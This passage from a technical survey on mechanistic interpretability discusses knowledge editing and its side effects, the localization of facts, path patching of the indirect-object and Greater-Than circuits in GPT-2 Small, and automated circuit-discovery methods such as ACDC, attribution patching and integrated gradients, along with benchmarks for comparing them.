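| 1 | −1.9 points |
| 2 | −66.7 points |
| 3 | −75.5 points |
| 4 | −75.4 points |

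Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly reduced accuracy on the preserved circle by 22.6 points on average. To measure how far an edit distorted the rings, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distances between all pairs of entity vectors in a matrix D, and compared it with the matrix D' after the edit:

distortion = ‖D' − D‖ / ‖D‖

For the corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to facts sharing parameters, so that updating one entity also shifts others.

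This is far worse than the small drop in specificity that Meng and colleagues reported. The toy model is tiny and its facts are tightly linked, so one edit probably disrupts it more than it would a large model. In Llama 3 8B, Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months. The edits distorted the model's ring of months and lowered its score on a general reasoning benchmark, and they did more damage when the false answers were further from the true ones. An edit can therefore change its target while disrupting much else, so success on the target alone doesn't show that the edit changed an isolated memory.

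### Edits in random places and facts in known places

The obvious control is to make an equally good edit somewhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They began with an existing method that uses probes to select 16 heads and adds a vector to each head's output. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random ones. But the method computed the vectors from the same activations it had used to choose the heads, which could have favoured the selected heads.

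Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best intervention they could find for each set of heads. Edits to the selected heads made the model about as truthful as an edit that could use all its heads, but edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full edit, though none of the five had scored well on the probes. These results show that even a near-perfect edit to a single head can't establish a location. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a stored fact, so facts may still have specific locations.

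Removing a component, by contrast, tests whether the model needs it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing selected attention heads can take away a targeted capability. This is better evidence that the model uses those heads, but it concerns capabilities rather than individual facts. Researchers also continue to develop editing methods that rely on finer localisation, such as the neuron-level method in *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025).

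In ordinary models, nobody knows where a fact is stored. If researchers use one localisation method to judge another, they learn only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the phone numbers, birth cities and other details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

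They then tested unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information from a model. The methods did well when judged by the model's answers, but their targeting of weights was highly imprecise, and attacks could bring the information back. When the researchers applied a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the information thoroughly and resisted such attacks.

Knowing the true location of a fact therefore helps with erasing it, at least in these models. This is compatible with causal tracing's failure to predict erasure in GPT-J, since tracing may not identify the weights that hold a fact. However, Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's details over random individual weights, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to do the same. Methods that look for facts in particular layers or neurons might be more precise on facts that a model learned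 normally, but those facts have no known location to check the results against.

### Why an edit can succeed where a fact is not stored

ROME optimises v for the model's final answer, so any vector that leads the rest of the model to "Paris" is acceptable, even if the chosen layer never contributed to "Seattle". The rank-one formula then makes the layer produce that vector whenever it receives the subject's key.

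Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the new vector can outweigh the other layers' contributions. Suppose layers 10 to 14 together add 6 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 5 adds 9 to the logit of "Paris". If nothing else affects the two logits, the logit of "Paris" is 3 higher, and "Paris" gets about 95% of the probability shared by the two answers. An early edit may also change the input to later layers so that their unedited weights produce the output they would for a landmark in Paris.

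*Does Localization Inform Editing?* proposes a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override information that has built up over five or ten others. The researchers did not test this hypothesis, which they find surprising because later layers depend on what earlier ones provide. It resembles the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Both groups cite the same 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering layers, but they disagree about whether it shows that the order matters much.

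*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) formalizes part of the argument by showing that whenever patching an MLP layer's neuron activations along a single direction changes the recalled fact, some rank-one edit to the layer's second matrix has the same effect on its output at that token. The existence of such an edit therefore shows that a signal from that layer can change the answer, but not that the layer supplied the original one. In the example above, the weights in layers 10 to 14 still produce "Seattle" after the edit, and undoing the change at layer 5 would restore the old answer.

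## Mapping a whole circuit by hand with path patching

Causal tracing and weight editing leave most of the steps between a prompt and its answer unexplained. To map a whole circuit, a researcher has to identify every component involved, show which ones pass information to which others, and work out what each does with it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attempted this for a simple task in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

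The task, indirect object identification, is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The answer is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall a fact. It could find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. To find out whether GPT-2 Small does something like this, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which corresponds to giving the correct name about 35 times the probability of the repeated one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

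### Patching a single connection

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output everywhere, so every later component can respond to the change. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"). Save the output of every head.
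2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it respond normally. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" connection can include MLP processing. The three-name prompt has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it lacks the information needed to choose between Mary and John.

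### Backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues began with the output as the receiver. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name mover heads, did most to favour the correct name. At the final "to", these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name mover heads, also attend to names but lower those names' logits.

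The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Using the name movers' queries as the receiver, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend mainly to the second "John". Patching these heads increased the name movers' attention to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

An S-inhibition head could pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts where only one of them was right. The results roughly fit a sum:

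logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position is right and −1 if the prompt swaps the positions of the two names. T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from earlier heads. Path patching into their values picked out four heads that act at the second "John". Two are duplicate token heads, which attend to the first "John", and two are induction heads, which attend to the word after it, "went". In this circuit, the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to a position rather than a prediction of the next word. The last step led to two previous token heads, which supply the keys that the induction heads match, as in the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues.

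Including some weaker heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
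| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies |

*The Same But Different* (2024) points out that path patching only identifies important heads. The evidence for the roles in the table comes from attention patterns and separate tests, and it is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' copying by analyzing their weights, but did not have time to do the same for the duplicate token and induction heads.

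They also left all the MLP layers in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit doesn't explain what those layers contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is fixed to its average output over three-name prompts.

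Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score.

A circuit can pass this test and still miss half the mechanism. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same heads have been removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this difference should be small:

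|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, removing the known copy leaves the circuit empty, while the model still answers correctly.

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain what the circuit was missing.

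Minimality requires each head v in the circuit to have a set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's score. For example, removing one of the S-inhibition heads in layer 7 reduced the score from 0.92 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads had already been removed. Every head passed, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's.

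A 13-head circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would have given no reason to include the other 13 heads. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was much less complete.

### Heads that compensate for each other

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to favour "Mary" more strongly, and the researchers added the eight most important of these to the circuit. Four of them behave much like name movers even in the intact model, while the other four behave in more varied ways.

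The negative heads also compensate, but by suppressing less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers already favour a word that appears in the context, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it can suppress a second "love". This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. On the name task, removing the name movers leaves the two negative heads with much less to suppress, and these heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

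Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.5 in response. Removing the name movers eliminates both effects, so the logit difference falls by only 1.5. A single ablation then understates the name movers' contribution by half, and backup heads can hide even more of it. Path patching to the output avoids this because it keeps the other heads frozen.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is probably not the whole explanation.

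Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and found that later layers partly made up for the loss of many heads. *The Hydra Effect* reports it during factual recall, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant for recalling a fact.

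### Greater-Than

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) maps another circuit in the same model, and MLP layers play a much larger part in it. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The model scored 81.7%, measured as the total probability it gave to valid two-digit endings minus the total it gave to invalid ones.

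Path patching replaced the start year with one ending in "01", which makes almost every ending valid. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to "32" and bring it to the end of the prompt. Projecting their outputs onto the vocabulary shows that they promote "32" itself. The MLP layers turn this into a preference for larger numbers. Layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) directly promote the years above the start year, while layer 8 works mainly through the later MLP layers.

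Hanna and colleagues also examined individual neurons in layer 10. A neuron's activation scales a fixed pattern of promoted and suppressed words, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes. But the ten most important neurons together roughly produced the right pattern.

When only the circuit's connections carried the real start year and everything else got "01", the model still scored 72.7%, so the circuit is largely sufficient for the task. In the reverse experiment, where only the circuit got "01", the score fell to −36.6%, so the circuit is also necessary.

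The circuit also works beyond the original template. With only the circuit's connections intact, the model kept 88.9% of its performance on prompts about price ranges. It kept 67.8% on prompts with a rising sequence of years, and adding one MLP layer and two heads to the circuit increased this to 90.3%. The model even uses the circuit where it gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it predicts numbers above 32.

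Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the MLP layers compare numbers in a general way or look up a memorised list of larger years for each start year.

### Connections for one task, states for many facts

Causal tracing and path patching both insert states from one run into another, but they support different claims. Causal tracing identifies the token positions and layers that matter on average across many kinds of fact. Wang and colleagues used path patching to study one task in 15 templates, and made claims about individual connections, such as the one from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query. They corrupted connections in an intact run, which tests whether each connection is necessary but not whether it is sufficient.

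The narrow set of prompts makes this detail possible, because the researchers knew each name's position and role in every prompt and could compare the same connection across thousands of examples. But a component's role on these prompts may not hold on others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the choice of data as part of the claim. In its general version of the method, a researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, patches all the others at once, and measures how much the output changes.

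They tested the textbook account of induction heads this way in a two-layer attention-only model on ordinary web text. The textbook paths explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss, where 0% is no better than assuming the heads don't matter. Allowing some extra routes through first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. Even a well-understood mechanism can account for only part of what the same heads do on varied text.

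### The same circuit on changed prompts

The circuit for indirect objects depends on detecting a repeated name, so repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into prompts where "Mary" was the correct answer. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on normal prompts. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect, so the longer text didn't cause the errors.

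The circuit itself did much better than the model on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured these logit differences:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

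The original circuit includes the connections from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but not those from the second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore hides the repetition of "Mary", so the circuit suppresses only "John". Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections, 10 for prompts with two mentions of "Mary" and 20 for prompts with three, which brought the circuit's behavior closer to the full model's. They needed no new heads, so the original 26 carry over to these prompts even though the simple rule of discarding repeated names fails on them.

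The order of the names matters too. Wang and colleagues had combined prompts that begin "When Mary and John" with ones that begin "When John and Mary". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features instead of whole heads and largely confirmed the original circuit, but found subtle differences between the two orders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier outputs caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order.

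One name mover received very different signals in the two groups. When "Mary" came second, several heads marked it with a feature that a language model described as the second item in a pair. When "Mary" came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues consider these descriptions only suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead grouped by template wording. An average over all templates can therefore describe a mechanism that doesn't exactly match what the model does on any single prompt.

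The original circuit also fails to explain most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the model made 884 errors on 100,000 ordinary prompts. When they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Errors are so rare that this mismatch barely affects the average logit difference.

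Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised agreement on errors to 29%. Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what these heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would read from "snack", the extended circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object affects which name the model chooses, even though it should be irrelevant to who receives it and is not part of the three-step rule.

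## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues mapped their 26 heads by choosing a receiver, patching the paths into it, and using the results to decide where to look next. This is slow because GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges between its components, and the search must start again for each new behaviour. Conmy and colleagues divided the usual procedure into three steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, then decides which units of the model to treat as nodes, and then patches edges repeatedly to remove those that don't matter. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with a program called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC).

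### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC needs prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted versions that don't. For indirect objects, the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. The program works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the signal on every edge, which is the output of the component that sends it.
2. Sort the nodes from the model's output back to its input.
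3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its signal with the corrupted value. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values too.
4. Compare the predictions of this reduced model with those of the full model. If the difference has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for every incoming edge of every node.

The difference in step 4 is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Write G for the full model, H for the graph so far, and H' for the same graph without the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge if:

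D(G‖H') − D(G‖H) < τ

One run on the indirect object identification task used a threshold of τ = 0.0575. If removing an edge raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.23, the edge would be removed because the increase of 0.03 is below the threshold, whereas an increase to 0.30 would mean keeping it. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so many small increases can add up.

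Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand. In one run on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in the hand-mapped circuit as Conmy and colleagues encoded it. It therefore found about a quarter of that circuit's edges, though these covered all five of its component types. In a run on the indirect object identification task, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

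To compare methods over many thresholds, the researchers plotted the share of edges found by hand that a method recovers against the share of other edges it includes. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for a random ranking. ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task, 0.85 on Greater-Than and 0.98 on a task in which a small model completes a Python function's documentation. It beat two older pruning methods on all three. These scores measure agreement with earlier researchers, who may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

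As a further check, Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a trained model, which destroys its ability to do the task. A search method should find no good circuit in the shuffled model. The two older methods could still find subgraphs that partly imitated the original model, especially when they replaced signals with zeros, so they seem more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

ACDC runs the model about once per edge. The search that kept nine heads treated each head as a single node and took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Larger experiments, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and a larger model has more edges and takes longer to run.

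The search can also miss heads that work against the correct answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC never found the negative name mover heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, where the graph had 443 edges and included many heads absent from the hand-made circuit.

Backup mechanisms cause a different error. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with two heads, either of which can produce the output alone. ACDC removes the first head it tests, because the second still produces the output. It then has to keep the second, so the order of testing alone determines which head ends up in the circuit.

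### Estimating every edge from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. A backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the gradient of the metric, or how fast the metric changes with each internal signal. Multiplying the gradient by the change a patch would make to a signal estimates the patch's effect without carrying it out.

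Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, let z_u be the output of u on the normal prompt and z'_u its output on the corrupted one. With L for the metric, the score is:

score(u → v) = (z'_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Suppose L is the logit of "Seattle" minus that of "Paris", the corrupted prompt changes the output of u by (−0.5, 0.2), and the gradient at v is (2, 1). The score is (−0.5)(2) + (0.2)(1) = −0.8, so patching the edge should lower the logit difference by 0.8. The input of v is a sum of earlier outputs, so the same gradient applies to every edge into v. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge in the model for a pair of prompts. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute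 values.

Edge attribution patching recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This surprised Syed and colleagues, because ACDC measures the effects that their method only estimates. In the small documentation model, the estimates explained 27% of the variation in the true effects, and the researchers concluded that the estimates were typically about double the true effects. But recovering a circuit mainly requires separating important edges from unimportant ones. On the indirect object task, only six edges outside the hand-made circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC on the edges that their fast method kept, which gave better results than the fast method alone.

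### Where the gradient is flat

A gradient describes the metric only near the point where the researcher computes it. Suppose a metric depends on one signal x as m = min(x, 1), so that it rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Method | Calculation | Change in m |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the signal | min(0, 1) − min(2, 1) | −1 |
| Use the gradient at x = 2 | (0 − 2) × 0 | 0 |
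| Use the average gradient from x = 0 to x = 2 | (0 − 2) × 0.5 | −1 |

The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so attribution patching assigns the signal no importance, even though removing it reduces the metric to zero. The gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its average over the whole path is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct effect of 1.

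Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this repair, known as integrated gradients, to score edges. They blend the embeddings of the corrupted and normal prompts in several proportions, compute the gradient for each blend, and use the average in place of the single gradient. With n blends, where s and s' are the normal and corrupted embeddings, the score becomes:

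score(u → v) = (z'_u − z_u) · (1/n) Σ_k ∂L/∂(input of v), at s' + (k/n)(s − s')

The sum runs from k = 1 to n. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient. In the example above, five steps give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimated change is −0.8, which is close to the true value.

Integrated gradients also make it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. On the normal prompt, the unpatched model has zero divergence from itself, which is the minimum, so the gradient is zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by using gradients from blended prompts, where the divergence is not at its minimum.

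The toy transformer with two interchangeable heads has a similar flat region. Suppose its output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y are the two heads' signals and both equal 1 on the normal prompt. The gradient for each signal is zero there, so attribution patching would miss both heads. If both signals fade from 1 to 0 together, the output starts to fall once each drops below 0.5, and the average gradient for each is 0.5. Integrated gradients would therefore give both heads equal credit, even though patching either one alone doesn't change the output.

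Hanna and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. In one task, which resembles factual recall, the model should complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. They looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Integrated gradients gave circuits at least as faithful as ordinary attribution patching on every task, and more faithful ones on many. Circuits based on real patching effects, which both methods approximate, sometimes did better than either.

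Their comparison also undermines the earlier practice of judging search methods by how much their circuits overlap with reference circuits. Both methods found circuits with high overlap, but those found by ordinary attribution patching were less faithful. A circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail because it lacks a few connections they depend on. Hanna and colleagues therefore argue that circuits should be tested for faithfulness even when overlap is high.

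*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead. A second-order estimate also accounts for how fast the gradient changes, which helps when the metric follows a smooth curve. It would not help in the example above if computed only at x = 2, because the curvature there is also zero.

### Learned masks and relevance patching

Scoring edges separately can misjudge edges that matter only in combination. Another group of methods learns which edges to keep all at once. Each edge gets an adjustable number a between 0 and 1, and its signal becomes a mixture:

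signal = a × normal value + (1 − a) × corrupted value

Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's predictions, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. At the end, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with an adapted version of an older method of this kind, which learns one number per component. Bhaskar and colleagues developed edge pruning, which learns one number per edge, and applied it to models as large as CodeLlama-13B. These methods require a new round of training for each behaviour.

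Relevance patching keeps the product used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient. Li and Subramani explain that it passes the output's importance backwards through the model, using rules that keep the total the same from layer to layer. It needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need one per blend. Relevance patching and integrated gradients often select quite different components for the same task.

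### A shared benchmark

Studies of these methods used different tasks, models and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers five models and four tasks, including identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

One part of the benchmark tests methods for locating circuits. A method could find faithful circuits at one size but not at another, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at many sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve. Attribution methods and methods that learn masks did best.

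The other part tests methods for finding a variable, such as the position of the right answer, inside a vector of activations. A method that learns a direction from labelled examples did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

Mueller and colleagues take these differences as a sign of real progress. The benchmark gives high scores to compact circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone understands what they compute.

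A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked especially well for locating circuits: combining the scores of several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Their success suggests that much of the error in a single ranking is noise that averaging or filtering can reduce.

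### Circuits with a proof

All of these methods check a circuit on a finite sample of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that can prove statements about a network for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. They join the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input, and the software tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. A similar construction lets the software prove that the circuit stays accurate when the removed components' values are replaced with any set of values those components could take on inputs in the region.

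Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. It combines the components by XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ each |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| 6 | Always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the full network outputs x₂. Components 1, 2 and 3 together also output x₂, and removing any one of them breaks this circuit. A search that removes one component at a time would stop there, even though removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which outputs x₂ alone. Components 2 and 4 also form a correct circuit, and neither can be removed. This circuit shares no component with the smallest one, which is component 1 alone.

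A single pass through the components takes a number of checks proportional to the size of the graph. Repeating passes until no single component can be removed gives a stronger guarantee, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the graph's size, reaching about a billion for 32,000 edges, and each check may require a proof. The experiments covered only vision models, where tiny input changes were enough to break circuits found by sampling. It is less obvious which region of inputs a proof about a language model should cover, because prompts consist of separate tokens, whereas pixel values vary continuously.

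### Learning how to prune

ACDC and its successors run a new search for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one pruning policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small, consisting of four versions each of the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Python documentation tasks. For each behaviour, the method first scores the graph's edges with integrated gradients and keeps the top 3,000. At each step, the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges from one component, or stops. The reward increases as the circuit shrinks, but there is a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

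Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviours. He also gave it a short period of extra training on each one. Faithfulness here is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they are no better than with every edge cut:

| New behaviour | Frozen policy: faithfulness | Edges | After extra training: faithfulness | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 0.997 | 628 | 0.995 | 390 |
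| Simple syllogism | 0.826 | 1,175 | 0.920 | 290 |
| Country to capital | 0.843 | 753 | 0.892 | 650 |
| Multiple choice | 0.874 | 819 | 0.933 | 700 |

Removing the frozen policy's circuits from the full model destroyed the behaviours, and random subgraphs of the same size were unfaithful. Where earlier work had identified the important heads, the circuits contained all or nearly all of them. No circuit of this kind had been published for recalling capitals, so no comparison was possible there.

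The policy has therefore learned something that transfers to new tasks. It still does worse than a separate search for each behaviour on both circuit size and compute, and it can only choose among edges that the gradient scores have already selected. Even after extra training, the country-to-capital circuit has 650 edges, far too many to interpret at a glance.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

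Most search methods average their scores over a dataset and return one circuit, as though the model handled every prompt in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition. The other, entity binding, uses prompts that put a key in box D and a rose in box C, for example, and then break off after "Box D contains the", where the answer is "key". Each circuit kept the top 5% of edges:

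| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits fail on each other's task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two. But the mixed circuit does well on both tasks, and its scores don't show that it is a mixture. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. The model has roughly a million edges, so even a circuit with only 5% of them has about 50,000.

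Even within one task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues tested this by writing 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three names instead of two. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two merely overlap.

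Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching. Their program scores every edge separately for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each group. It fully separated prompts from different tasks without any labels. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, it placed the two variants largely in different groups, although the researchers had set the number of groups. For four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them, and for a fifth they did so more weakly. Random grouping produced a visible division for two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping by scores was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need to be tested.

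### What the researcher still chooses

Automation leaves the first two steps of the workflow to the researcher, and those choices strongly affect what the search finds. In the experiments of Conmy and colleagues, changing only the metric or the replacement values changed ACDC's agreement with the hand-made circuits:

| Metric | Replacement | Python documentation | Greater-Than | Indirect objects |
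|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Task's own metric | Corrupted prompt | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

ACDC found the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit using the task's own metric at one threshold. Across all thresholds, that metric did no better than a random ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how ACDC would perform on a task with no known circuit to guide the choice of metric and threshold.

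Replacing activations with zeros worked badly on the indirect-object task but perfectly on two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. On those two transformers, using activations from corrupted prompts instead scored only 0.68 and 0.20. No single replacement was best on every task.

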